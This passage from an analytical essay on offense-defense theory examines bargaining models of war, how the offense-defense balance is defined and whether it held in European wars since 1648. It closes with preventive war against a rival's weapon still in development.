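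Fearon's more basic objection is that most of these arguments explain why war becomes more attractive, or tension greater, without explaining what stops two governments from finding a deal that both prefer to fighting. In his bargaining model, the advantage of striking first is the clearest exception. In the earlier example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, war costs each side a tenth of the stake, and both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. If striking first adds 0.05 to either side's chance of winning, attacking is worth 0.55 to A and 0.35 to B, so the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.65. If f is the gain from striking first, the width of the range is cA + cB − 2f. Once f is greater than 0.1 in this example, no split is better for both sides than attacking, although both would be better off if neither could attack.

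Secrecy also fits the bargaining model well, because it adds to the private information that can keep states from finding a deal. The temptation of easy conquest fits less well. If conquest becomes easier for one state and its rival's prospects worsen by the same amount, the range of acceptable splits moves but does not shrink. It shrinks if one state's value for attacking rises by more than the other's falls. In the original example, attacking is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so no acceptable split remains if the sum of these values rises by more than 0.2, even if only A's value rises.

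### Real and perceived advantage

Van Evera separately argues that if leaders believe attackers have the advantage, they will act on that belief, and all ten dangers will follow even if it is false. He considers this the more important version of his theory. By his account, attackers have seldom had a real advantage in modern times, but governments have often imagined one. He counts only two cases since 1789 in which an unprovoked aggressor overran a great power, and France was the victim in both, in 1870–71 and 1940.

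The perceptual version could explain many more wars, but it weakens the link between technology and war. If leaders believe conquest is easy when it is actually hard, the weapons alone cannot explain their decision to go to war. Part of the explanation must be how armies choose their doctrines, or what leaders remember of the last war. Van Evera admits that the causes of these illusions are obscure. A new weapon may still be partly responsible, since people more easily hold false hopes about something they have never seen in battle.

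The two versions also need different evidence. Researchers can test the claim about real advantage by looking at how easily attackers took territory, but to test the claim about beliefs, they have to find out what leaders expected before choosing war or peace. A government's decision to attack is not enough to show that it thought attacking was easy.

### Three ways to define the balance

Under Jervis's definition, the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Later scholars tried to define "easier" more precisely, but their definitions do not all measure the same thing.

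Van Evera defines the offense-defense balance as the ease of conquest. One could measure it by the chance that a determined aggressor would conquer a state with similar resources, or by how much larger the aggressor's resources would have to be to succeed. He accepts that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he says the offense dominates when conquest is merely easier than usual. He counts anything that affects the ease of conquest as part of the balance, including alliances and neutral states' willingness to help a victim. Fearon thinks that including so much comes close to making the theory true by definition, because states may join defensive alliances mainly when they are satisfied with what they have, and satisfied states obviously fight less.

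In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If a defender spends $10 billion and an attacker would need $30 billion to break through, the ratio is three, and a new weapon that lowers it to two has helped attackers. They apply the ratio to a particular pair of states and assume that both use their forces as well as they can. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) reports the complaint that this approach neglects how the two sides' choices affect each other in war and still fails to separate the balance from the states' power and skill.

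Fearon defines a shift towards offense as an increase in A − D, where A is the value to a state of attacking its rival and D is the value of defending against an attack by that rival. A wide sea between two countries reduces A − D, because it makes invading harder and resisting an invasion easier. The spread of better supply systems from the late seventeenth century also reduced it. Before then, a king had to pay his army while it was at home, but it could live largely by plunder abroad, which made attacking relatively cheap. Louis XIV remarked before his 1667 war with Spain that it would be more convenient to send his army into Spanish lands than to keep feeding it at his subjects' expense.

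On this definition, the balance can shift towards offense without giving anyone a stronger reason to attack. Suppose attacking is worth 0.5 to a state and defending is worth 0.4, until new artillery makes battles far more destructive for nearby towns and reduces the value of defending to 0.2. The difference has grown from 0.1 to 0.3, but attacking is still worth 0.5. Fearon concludes that the bargaining range need not shrink, because a state can choose whether to attack but not whether to be attacked. If the artillery also somewhat lowers the value of attacking, the range will widen.

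That conclusion seems right for two governments calmly comparing a deal with a war, but it is less reassuring in a crisis. A state that expects its rival to attack has to compare striking first with being struck, and the new artillery has made being struck much worse. This fear, the same one as in Rousseau's story of the hunters, depends on D as well as A.

### Tanks and the balance of power

Fearon argues that people often mistake a change in the balance of power, the relative strength of particular states, for a change in the offense-defense balance. He uses tanks as an example. Many accounts hold that tanks gave attackers the advantage in the 1930s and that hardly anyone outside Germany realised it. Yet in the 1970s and 1980s, when NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had huge numbers of tanks in central Europe, analysts commonly judged that defenders had the advantage there, even leaving nuclear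 weapons aside.

Germany's advantage over France in 1940 was mainly in how it used its tanks. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe write in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that Germany put nearly all its armour into ten independent divisions, while France spread more of its tanks among the infantry. Suppose that before these divisions existed, Germany had a 40 percent chance of winning if it attacked France and a 60 percent chance if France attacked first. If the new divisions raised those chances to 70 and 90 percent, Germany would be much more dangerous, but it would still be 20 points more likely to win by defending. Only the balance of power would have changed. If the chances rose to 70 and 65 percent instead, Germany would do better attacking, and the offense-defense balance would have shifted as well.

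The distinction matters for predicting war. A gain in German strength need not lead to war if everyone recognises it. If France fails to recognise it, the danger is the one Blainey described, that the two countries disagree about their relative strength. Offense-defense theory describes a different danger, in which both sides gain from attacking first.

Jervis would still call the tank an offensive weapon, with some justification. He agrees with the strategist Bernard Brodie that France could have halted the German attack by using its own tanks properly. But Germany needed tanks to break through the French lines whether or not France had any, while France needed them only because Germany had them. Delegates at the disarmament conferences between the wars agreed on very little, but most accepted that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful to a state planning an attack.

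An assessment of how tanks affect the balance between offense and defense in general should assume that both sides use them well, but estimating how likely Germany was to attack in a particular year requires knowing the doctrines that Germany and its opponent actually had.

### Is the concept too vague?

Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars used the term "offense-defense balance" in so many senses that it was too vague to be of much use in theory. Some meant how easy it is to take territory, while others meant the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs, or the incentive to strike first. The same technology can favor offense in one sense but not in another. For example, if both sides have missiles that are easy to destroy on the ground, each has a strong incentive to strike first, but neither could use the missiles to take and hold territory.

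Even with an agreed definition, it is hard to judge the balance from weapons alone. Fearon points out that nineteenth-century armies gained both mobility, which might help attackers, and breech-loading rifles, which might help defenders, and nobody has a good way to combine the two effects. A technology may also affect two states differently. If more destructive battles make a democracy's citizens fight harder when invaded, a weapon that favours attack for a dictatorship may favour defence for the democracy. Critics add that inventive commanders can usually find a way to attack successfully whatever the technology. Fearon replies that one should also ask how well they can defend.

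Glaser and Kaufmann think one can avoid classifying weapons as offensive or defensive. Military planners already estimate what forces one country would need to defeat another, and such an estimate covers all the weapons at once. But each estimate applies only to those two countries, and Glaser and Kaufmann give up the idea of a single balance for the whole international system. They therefore have no system-wide measure to explain why one century had more wars than another.

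Fearon prefers to judge whether attackers or defenders had the advantage in a period by how its wars went. Attackers had it if wars tended to be short and decisive, and defenders had it if wars dragged on with little change of territory. It would be circular to infer an offensive advantage from attackers' victories and then use it to explain those victories, but Levy himself accepted that the same kind of measure could be used to explain how often wars start. The measure requires decades of wars, so it is of little help in forecasting the effects of a new weapon.

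Lynn-Jones responds to the vagueness by abandoning the search for one definition. He suggests that there are several offense-defense theories, with different balances for pairs of states, regions and the world, and different predictions for each. This is probably the best way to research the subject, but it makes the theory harder to defend. Evidence that first-strike advantages make crises dangerous no longer supports the claim that cheap transport or easy conquest leads to more wars.

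### Why decisive weapons could make leaders cautious

Even with better definitions, it is unclear whether an offensive advantage makes war more likely. Fearon argues that it may make war less likely, because offensive technology tends to make a war's outcome more variable. A king who loses a war may give up a border town when fortresses are strong and armies slow, but he may lose his capital when armies can move fast and supply themselves over long distances. A leader who cares above all about survival will accept a more modest settlement to avoid that risk.

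Fearon illustrates this with a state whose satisfaction equals the square root of its share of the territory. Gaining the first quarter raises its satisfaction from 0 to 0.5, and gaining the other three-quarters raises it only from 0.5 to 1. Such a state is risk-averse, because losing territory would reduce its satisfaction more than gaining the same amount would increase it. If war costs nothing and ends in total victory or total defeat with equal probability, the state's expected satisfaction from war is 0.5. A guaranteed quarter of the territory gives it the same satisfaction, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. An identical rival has the same preference, so both would rather accept any split between 0.25 and 0.75 than fight.

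Now suppose that the war can also end in a stalemate that leaves each side with half the territory, and that all three results are equally likely. Expected satisfaction becomes (0 + √0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.57. A guaranteed share of about 0.32 (0.57 squared) gives the same satisfaction. Each side now demands at least that much, so the bargaining range shrinks to between 0.32 and 0.68. A state that fights can still expect half the territory on average, so the range shrinks only because war has become less risky.

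The result depends on attitudes to risk. If both states valued territory in proportion to its size, a war would be worth half the territory to each, with or without the chance of a stalemate. Leaders who enjoy risk, perhaps because they seek honour in it, would find the more decisive war more attractive. Fearon thinks that most states dislike gambling with their survival. This is plausible, but his argument holds only if the people who decide on war dislike it too.

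He also acknowledges that the same technologies may favour whoever strikes first, and that quick wars may be less costly. Both effects shrink the range. His example can show how large a first-strike advantage would cancel the benefit of caution. Suppose that war is all or nothing, but that the side that strikes first wins with a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.5. Each side's attack is then worth a guaranteed share of 0.57², or 0.32, and the range is as narrow as it was with stalemates, so any larger advantage would outweigh the benefit of caution. If the probability of winning by striking first exceeds about 0.71, no peaceful split is left that both sides prefer to attacking.

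Van Evera accepts the logic of Fearon's argument but doubts that it matters in practice, because he finds very few policymakers who gave an offensive advantage as a reason for caution. This challenge is fair but perhaps not decisive, because a minister who fears losing the capital may argue that a war is too dangerous without mentioning the offense-defense balance.

### A model that moves from peace to war

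The case for the traditional view is clearest in a model by Bressler and colleagues, based on later work by Fearon. Two identical states each spend part of their income on arms. They also care about a disputed issue, which they divide equally in peace. Each can attack or hold back. The loser of a war disappears and gets nothing from then on. The winner gets the disputed issue and the loser's territory, pays the costs of the war, and no longer needs an army because it has no rival left.

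Suppose each state has a yearly income of 1 and spends 0.2 of it on arms. The disputed issue is worth 0.2 a year to the winner of a war, and the other side's territory is worth 0.5 a year. War costs the winner 0.1 a year, and each state values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. With these numbers, attacking a peaceful rival is better than peace if the attacker has more than about a 57 percent chance of winning.

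If defenders have the advantage, an attacker's chance of winning is below 50 percent, neither state attacks, and peace is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices that neither state would want to change on its own. If attackers win 60 percent of the time, each state prefers to attack whatever the other does, and war is the only equilibrium. In between, at 53 percent for example, peace and war are both equilibria. Neither state would attack a rival it expected to stay peaceful, but a state that expects an attack does better to attack at the same time, with an even chance of winning, than to defend, with a 47 percent chance. This is Jervis's security dilemma, in which the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

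Bargaining would not prevent war when the attacker's advantage is at its extreme. If two identical states each prefer attacking to living in peace with an equal share of everything they have between them, any unequal division would make the state with the smaller share even more willing to attack.

The burden of arms affects the chance of success a state needs before it attacks. If the winner had to keep paying for its army after victory, attacking would require about a 65 percent chance rather than 57. If both states spent 40 percent of their income on arms instead of 20, a 44 percent chance would be enough, so a state might attack even though defenders had the advantage. In the fuller version of the model, states choose how much to spend, and they need more arms to deter each other as attacking becomes easier. Bressler and colleagues still find that war becomes more likely, but they conclude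 that a quick war could sometimes leave states better off on average than an expensive peace. They also warn that leaders have often expected short wars and got long ones, as North Korea did when it invaded the South in 1950.

Fearon and Bressler and colleagues reach opposite conclusions largely because the technologies they model have different effects. In Fearon's square-root example, the technology makes a stalemate less likely but leaves each side with the same chance of winning. In the model by Bressler and colleagues, it makes the attacker more likely to win. Bressler and colleagues also assume that states care only about their average payoff. If the two states in the illustration valued each year's income as its square root, an attacker would need about a 75 percent chance of winning instead of 57 percent. Risk aversion would keep the peace for longer, but not against a weapon that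 made victory nearly certain, because attacking would then carry little risk.

A high enough cost of war would also reverse the result. If even certain victory is worse than peace, no state attacks, however great the advantage to attackers. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition. In the illustration, it is met once the war costs the winner more than 0.73 a year, nearly three-quarters of its original income. They suggest nuclear weapons as a possible example, provided both sides could retaliate after being attacked. For such weapons, the cost of war may matter more than whether they favour attack or defence.

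Finally, the model contains only two states, so no outsider can come to a victim's aid. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of winning if its neighbour fights alone, but only a 40 percent chance if a third state helps the neighbour, and the third state is as likely to help as to stay out. The attacker's overall chance of winning is then 60 percent. With the numbers used above, a state that cared only about its average payoff would attack, but a state with the square-root attitude to risk would not.

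## Offense-defense theory tested on European wars since 1648

Plausible models give different answers about whether an advantage to attackers makes war more likely, so the argument depends heavily on the historical record. Testing the theory against that record requires identifying the periods when attackers had the advantage, which is hard to judge from the weapons of the time. Van Evera counts railways among the inventions that helped defenders, who could send reserves to a threatened point by train. Invaders could not use the same lines, because the defenders tore up the track as they retreated or had built it to a different gauge. Yet Evan Luard, a British scholar of war whom Fearon cites, thought railways helped produce the short, decisive wars of the nineteenth century. The political scientist John Mearsheimer has even questioned whether greater mobility favours the attacker in tank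 warfare.

Fearon applies his own test, which treats short, decisive wars as a sign that attackers had the advantage. He divides European history at the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars and at the First World War, because these most surprised people at the time. The method also partly reflects what leaders believed, since they tend to expect the next war to resemble the last few. His figures come from Levy's catalogue.

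| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars between great powers | 6 years | about 5 months |
| Wars involving at least one great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average great-power battle deaths in wars involving a great power | 152,000 | 39,000 |

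Jervis expected wars to be both frequent and short when attackers have the advantage. After 1815 wars were much shorter, but great powers fought each other less than a third as often as before. Fearon remarks that if the nineteenth century had been full of short, decisive wars, scholars would have called it striking confirmation of the theory. It therefore seems fair to count the actual record against the theory.

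The figures also fit badly with the eighteenth century's reputation as an age of limited war. Wars after 1815 killed soldiers at a faster rate, but they ended so quickly that they usually killed fewer in total. Great-power wars killed an average of about 32,000 soldiers a year before 1789 and fewer than 5,000 a year after 1815, if years of peace are included.

### Fortresses and mass armies

Military historians broadly agree that defenders had the advantage in the earlier period, mainly because of its fortresses. In the seventeenth century, engineers such as Vauban, who worked for Louis XIV, improved an Italian fortress design that used low, thick walls and projecting bastions, until it more than made up for the growing power of artillery. An invader who marched past a fortress exposed his supply line to its garrison. If he left troops to watch it, he weakened his main force, and a full siege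 took a lot of time and money. According to the historian Michael Howard, most generals thought themselves lucky to manage one or two successful sieges in a campaign.

The armies were also hard to use boldly. Many soldiers were mercenaries or poor men whom the state had forced into service, and they were likely to desert if allowed to march at night or forage unguarded. Martin van Creveld doubts that supply was the main constraint. He thinks armies could march rapidly but had little reason to when the march ended in a siege. Frederick the Great concluded that the most a prince could expect from a string of victories was a small frontier town, or some land that would never repay the expense.

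In the 1790s, revolutionary France raised a mass army of more committed soldiers. Such an army could leave a detachment at each fortress and still advance with a large force. It could also live off the countryside, because its soldiers were less likely to desert. Better roads and supply systems, and later railways, made mass armies faster still. After Napoleon, a state that lost one or two battles might find the enemy in its capital, which Fearon says had almost never happened in a war between great powers before 1804.

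Historians agree less about the second half of the nineteenth century. Fearon concedes that, according to the most sophisticated arguments, breech-loading rifles and railways helped defenders in principle. But most European wars of the time, from France's war with Austria in 1859 to the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, were brief and ended in decisive battles. Fearon's method is to give more weight to how the wars went than to the effects the weapons should have had.

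### How far to trust the comparison

Four wars is a small sample, but chance alone probably does not explain the decline. If great-power wars had broken out independently and at the same rate in both periods, the chance of four or fewer of the 24 falling in the later one would have been only about 1 percent. A more serious problem is that Fearon has only two periods to compare, so anything else that changed between 1789 and 1815 could also explain the difference. If one counts every war that involved a great power, the rate fell only from 0.22 to 0.18 a year. The comparison is evidence against the idea that an offensive advantage greatly increases the risk of war, but it hardly shows that such an advantage reduces the risk.

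Fearon's dates also leave out the years from 1792 to 1815, when the mass army was new and Europe was almost constantly at war. A defender of the theory could reasonably call those years the best evidence for it. Fearon answers that adding the Revolutionary Wars to the earlier period and Napoleon's to the later one gives similar results, and that great-power wars still average only 0.055 a year if the later period runs to 1995. But an average over a century could easily hide a short, dangerous period just after an innovation, before other states have copied it. In that case, the wars may have come more from France's lead over its neighbours, or from disagreement about how large that lead was, than from a general advantage to attackers.

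Governments may also have adapted their diplomacy to the danger. After defeating Napoleon, the great powers formed the Concert of Europe and consulted one another to keep disputes from leading to war. Fearon suggests that they understood what a mass army could do and tacitly agreed to keep their forces small, knowing that rivals would match any state that did otherwise. If so, fear of the new way of fighting contributed to the peace by leading governments to cooperate. The historian Paul Schroeder gives more credit to the peace settlement, which resolved many of the problems that had kept eighteenth-century states at war. On either account, the nineteenth century does not show that offensive technology is safe without such diplomacy.

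The length of a war also depends on more than how easy it is to attack. Van Evera notes that Bismarck stopped fighting Austria in 1866 partly because he feared that France or Russia would intervene. Leaders also choose which wars to start. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict*, points out that at least one side in any war must have thought conditions good enough to gamble on when it broke out. If nineteenth-century leaders attacked only when they expected to win quickly, their wars would have been short even if attacking had not generally become easier. Fearon acknowledges that a technology could make stalemates rarer without helping attackers more than defenders, so his method may partly measure how risky war was.

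He thinks greater risk kept the peace, because leaders feared that they might lose everything in a defeat. From 1648 until the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues found that between 1815 and 1975, about 19 percent of governments that fought a war lost power violently during it or within three years of its end, roughly twice the rate for states at peace. The figure was 30 percent for those that lost and 44 percent for those that lost a war they had started.

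Fearon adds that great powers won 74 percent of the wars they started in the nineteenth century, compared with slightly over half in each of the three previous centuries. He takes this as a sign that they had become more careful, but attackers would also have won more often if attacking had become easier. The French Revolution had also discredited the divine right of kings, which made defeat more dangerous for rulers whatever weapons their enemies had. Fearon thinks this political change and the mass army worked together, and his comparison cannot separate their effects.

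### Railways, guns and tanks

Case studies can examine whether the leaders who chose war had a particular technology in mind. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, looked at four innovations since 1850: railways, new artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. Offense-defense theorists have generally assumed that mobility helps attackers, who must cover ground, and that firepower helps defenders, who must stop them. Lieber concludes that technology occasionally favours one side or the other, but that leaders' beliefs about this have had little effect on the likelihood of war.

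Railways helped defenders as well as attackers, although they should have favoured attackers by bringing more men and supplies to the front and shortening mobilisation. They helped Prussia in 1866, when it had five lines for moving troops towards the frontier and Austria had one. That advantage came from having more lines, and Austria would have benefited had the numbers been reversed. Railways also became less useful once an army crossed the border and left its own lines behind, and in the First World War they carried defenders to a threatened point faster than attackers could advance. In his Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Lieber's later book, *War and the Engineers*, Damon Coletta reports Lieber's broader finding that states can use mobility for defensive as well as offensive ends.

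Faith in railways is also unlikely to have led Prussia to choose war. Van Evera, whose theory Lieber attacks, attributes Bismarck's opportunity in 1866 to diplomacy. Britain, France and Russia stayed neutral, which left Prussia free to fight Austria without their intervention. Railways probably made the plan more attractive, but they do not explain why the opportunity arose that year.

In theory, the new artillery and small arms should have favoured defenders and made war less tempting. Artillery does not fit this prediction well, since Luard credits its increased firepower with making quick, overwhelming victories possible. In 1870 French infantry had a better rifle than the Germans and inflicted heavy losses with it, but superior German artillery helped decide the war within weeks. Firepower did stop attackers for most of the First World War, although they eventually learned to reduce its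 effect by spreading out and using cover.

Leaders' beliefs about these weapons are harder to establish. Van Evera (1984) argued that as the defenders' advantage grew before 1914, Europeans became more convinced that attackers would win quickly. If he is right, they went to war with a false idea of what their weapons could do, and the war fits the perceptual version of the theory even though the weapons favoured defence. Lieber's conclusion implies that such beliefs did little to cause the war. The disagreement depends largely on what governments expected in July 1914.

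Tanks, the most familiar example of an offensive weapon, helped Germany overrun France in May 1940, after Germany had started the war by invading Poland in September 1939. According to Coletta, Lieber portrays Germany's new armoured warfare as a sudden discovery in the French campaign. If so, confidence in it cannot explain why Hitler went to war. Coletta finds Lieber's account hard to reconcile with research on how the German army reorganised and experimented throughout the interwar years, and Van Evera writes that Hitler firmly believed in the new methods when many other Germans doubted them. But Van Evera traces that belief to a general faith in attack, which Hitler had absorbed from social Darwinist propaganda in his youth, so it is unclear how much the tank influenced his decision to go to war.

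The new methods had a clearer effect on when Germany attacked France. Germany held back in the autumn of 1939 and attacked only after its generals had developed a plausible plan for a decisive victory. The two countries were already at war, so this decision concerned the conduct of the war, not its onset.

Britain, France and the Soviet Union may have made war more likely by underestimating the strength of the offense. Van Evera thinks their faith in defense made German expansion seem less frightening and weakened their will to unite against Hitler. If he is right, beliefs about the offense-defense balance mattered more than Lieber allows, but a belief in defense encouraged war, the opposite of what the theory usually predicts.

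Lieber separates technology from the doctrine that governs its use. He argues that equipment is easier to measure, and that powerful armies soon learn to use it well. Coletta replies that some armies adapt much sooner than others. This is a serious objection to inferring the risk of war from equipment alone, because a lead of even a few years may give a state enough time to start a war.

### Van Evera's reading of the record

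Van Evera divides European history into shorter periods than Fearon does, and counts diplomacy, such as neutral states' readiness to help a victim of attack, as part of the offense-defense balance. His ratings appear to support the theory, especially the version based on how states perceive the balance.

| Period | Military factors favoured | Diplomacy favoured | Leaders thought the overall balance favoured | Great-power warfare |
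|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Neither clearly | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither clearly | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
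| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

He supports these ratings with evidence about particular decisions. In 1792 France, Austria and Prussia each thought its opponents were close to collapse. A Prussian leader told officers they would need few new horses, because "the comedy will not last long." In 1875, by contrast, Britain and Russia together warned Germany that they would not tolerate another attack on France, and no war followed.

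How well the theory fits the record depends heavily on whether offense or defense had the advantage from 1816 to 1856. Van Evera thinks defense did, because conservative governments gave up the mass army, which required a degree of popular government. Fearon objects that these governments still knew how to raise mass armies, and that when every army is small, the first state to raise a large one gains a great advantage by attacking. Fearon's focus on what was technically possible, rather than on the armies that existed, seems more relevant to whether technology causes war, since the decision to do without mass armies was political. If he is right, nearly four decades of great-power peace coincided with an offensive advantage.

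The ratings for warfare also seem to combine the number of wars with their size. Van Evera rates warfare from 1890 to 1918 as high, but great powers went to war with one another only once in those years, or twice if Japan already counted as a great power in 1904. That is at most 0.07 wars a year, half the rate in Fearon's earlier period, yet Van Evera rates warfare before 1792 as only medium. The First World War was catastrophic, but a theory of war onset has to explain how often wars start, whatever their size.

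Including diplomacy makes the theory look stronger but adds no evidence about weapons. Van Evera himself says that between 1856 and 1871 military changes helped both attackers and defenders, and that the opportunity for conquest came from British isolation and Russian indifference. According to a review from Air University Press, Richard Betts and other critics complain that combining so many factors produces a "gross megavariable". The ratings for military factors alone still lend the theory some support, since both periods that favoured attackers had a great deal of war and three of the five that favoured defenders had little. But there are only eight periods, and changing the disputed rating for 1816 to 1856 would greatly weaken this pattern.

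Van Evera also compares countries. Prussia, and later Germany, had the least defensible borders and started the most major wars, while Britain and the United States, protected by water, joined several European wars but rarely helped to start one. Fearon reaches a different conclusion by counting all wars since 1815. France fought 22, Britain and Russia 19 each, and Germany fewer than half as many as any of them. He thinks well-protected states could fight on the edges of their empires without risking an enemy army reaching their capitals. Both patterns may be real, but Van Evera's is more relevant to great-power war because most of the imperial wars were against weaker opponents. Prussia also wanted to unite Germany under its rule, a motive for war that Britain lacked.

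Van Evera's evidence from ancient China is harder for critics to dismiss. Defenders won the three great battles between the states of Tsin and Ch'i in 632, 598 and 567 BCE. Conscript infantry and better siege engines then made conquest easier, and relations between states became much more violent. The number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven by the late fifth century and one by the late third. Defeat could end a state, but that danger evidently did not make rulers cautious enough to keep the peace.

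### Statistical studies

Researchers have also tested the theory statistically, with conflicting results. Adams (2003), in *Attack and conquer*, studied great powers between 1800 and 1997 and found that attack and conquest were more common when offense had the advantage. She treats deterrence separately from defense because a state with nuclear weapons may be unable to stop an attack but can still punish the attacker. This helps avoid the older theory's confusion of the two. But the nuclear age has also been a long period of great-power peace, so a result from the whole sample is weaker evidence about conventional weapons than it may seem.

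Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They studied wars and militarised disputes, a broader category that includes threats and displays of force, across the whole international system. They used event-count models, which estimate how the number of events in a period varies with other conditions. Their results cast doubt on the claim that shifts in the offense-defense balance have an important effect on either wars or disputes, and other theories of international relations explained the record better.

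The two studies cover somewhat different questions, since Adams looks only at great powers. A system-wide test covers more conflicts, but a system-wide balance may mean little if Glaser and Kaufmann are right that the balance exists only between particular states. Any such test also depends on a judgement about which periods favoured attackers, and more sophisticated statistics cannot resolve disagreements over that judgement, such as the one about the years after 1815.

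Rudloff (2013) tested two related theories, though not the offense-defense balance itself, on major powers from 1820 to 2000. Defensive realists, including Jervis and Van Evera, think states can often be secure without seeking ever more power, while offensive realists think states will take power whenever they can. Rudloff found little support for either view across the whole period, but more for the defensive view when he examined the years before the First World War and after the Second separately. His findings show how much a result can depend on the choice of dates.

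The balance may have a real effect that such averages largely hide. Blagden argues that politics determines how fiercely states compete, while the balance influences whether a state thinks it can achieve its aims by attacking without unacceptable losses. The balance would therefore have little effect on states with no reason to fight. Suppose one pair of states in twenty are bitter rivals with a 2 percent chance of war each year, and the other pairs have no chance of war. The average annual risk is 0.1 percent. If a new weapon doubles the risk for bitter rivals but a peace settlement reduces their number to one pair in fifty, the average falls to 0.08 percent, even though the weapon has made war more likely in every remaining rivalry. Something similar may have happened after 1815, when the powers settled many old quarrels soon after mass armies had made defeat far more dangerous.

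## How a weapon still in development can cause war today

The European record gives little reason to think that easy attack causes many great-power wars. But a weapon can affect the decision to fight even if it doesn't favour attackers, and before anyone has built it. If the finished weapon would make a rival much stronger, a state may prefer war now to the settlement it would have to accept later. Fearon showed that this can happen even when both governments agree about their relative strength now and in the future, so Blainey's theory that wars start from disagreement about relative strength does not cover it. Fearon illustrates the declining state's fear with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great leverage over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would never have invaded.

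### The cost of waiting

Fearon extends the bargaining model over many periods, such as years. Suppose the stake is worth 1 a year to whoever controls it, and each state values next year's income at a fraction d of this year's. If d is 0.9, permanent control is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − d), or 10. The winner of a war keeps the whole stake permanently, and fighting costs each side c once. The declining state would win with probability p1 today but only p2 from next year, when its rival's weapon will be ready.

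Attacking now is worth p1/(1 − d) − c to the declining state. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole stake, worth 1. From next year the rival will concede only enough to make fighting pointless, which is p2/(1 − d) − c, or nothing if that figure is negative. The declining state therefore attacks if

p1/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, p2/(1 − d) − c).

| Chance of winning, now and next year | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can be worth | Result |
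|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 2.8 | War |
| 0.5, then 0.45 | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.7, then 0.66 | 1 | 6 | 6.04 | Peace |
| 0.7, then 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 0.7, then 0.3 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

If a rival's new weapon is about to cut a state's chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.3, the state would rather fight now than wait, even if the rival conceded the whole stake for a year. Both would do better under a permanent deal that gave the declining state between 60 and 80 percent of the stake than by fighting, but the rival would have no reason to honour it once the weapon was ready. If the chance falls only from 0.5 to 0.45, the rival can prevent war by conceding 85 percent of the stake this year and 35 percent each year after that.

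The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the fall from 0.7 to 0.3 took ten years, at 0.04 a year, the rising state could keep the peace throughout by giving up 96 percent of the stake at first and a little less each year.

Raising the cost of war from 1 to 3 makes attacking less attractive, but it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later, so that state can expect a worse peace if it waits. As a result, the advantage of attacking falls only from 3.2 to 3. Above 3, the later threat is worthless and waiting cannot get any worse, so each further increase in cost reduces the advantage of attacking by the full amount. Any cost above 6 removes the incentive to attack, but 6 is 60 percent of everything the stake will ever be worth. In this example, making war more destructive does little to deter a preventive attack unless war becomes catastrophic.

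Powell (2006) considers the most that a rising state could credibly promise its rival. The rising state would never accept less than it could get by fighting, but it might give up everything else. In the example with a fall to 0.3, it could get 6 by fighting next year, which leaves up to 4 for the declining state. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4, or 4.6, to the declining state, which is less than the 6 it could get by attacking now. If the declining state's chance fell only to 0.6, waiting would be worth 5.5 under Fearon's assumptions, and it would attack. A rising state that gave up as much as it credibly could would raise that value to 7.3, which is enough to prevent the attack.

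Powell's general condition for war is that power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example with a fall to 0.3, war is worth 2 to the rising state today and 6 next year, or 5.4 after discounting. The shift of 3.4 exceeds the surplus of 2, so no credible promise can prevent war.

This argument makes weapons especially important because a weapon that works can change the balance of power within a year. Economic growth usually changes it slowly, and if the model is right, states can adjust to slow changes. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, although theorists of preventive war had usually attributed them to economic growth.

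A rising state that sees the danger has a reason to limit its own strength. Fearon sees this motive behind the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A government could similarly stop work on a weapon, but this would reassure its rival only if the rival could check that the work had stopped.

### When the forecast is a guess

Few governments know when a rival will finish a weapon, or whether it will. Suppose the weapon might succeed this year, and success would cut the declining state's chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.3. If the weapon fails, the state faces the same choice next year. With a war cost of 1, attacking now is worth 6. Waiting is worth up to 6.4 if the weapon is certain to fail this year and up to 2.8 if it is certain to succeed. The declining state attacks only if it thinks the chance of success is above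 one in nine.

A state has a reason to wait while a rival's weapon still seems distant. If it puts the chance of the weapon arriving at 2 percent a year for four years and 20 percent in the fifth, it will wait four years and then attack, running about an 8 percent risk that the weapon will arrive first.

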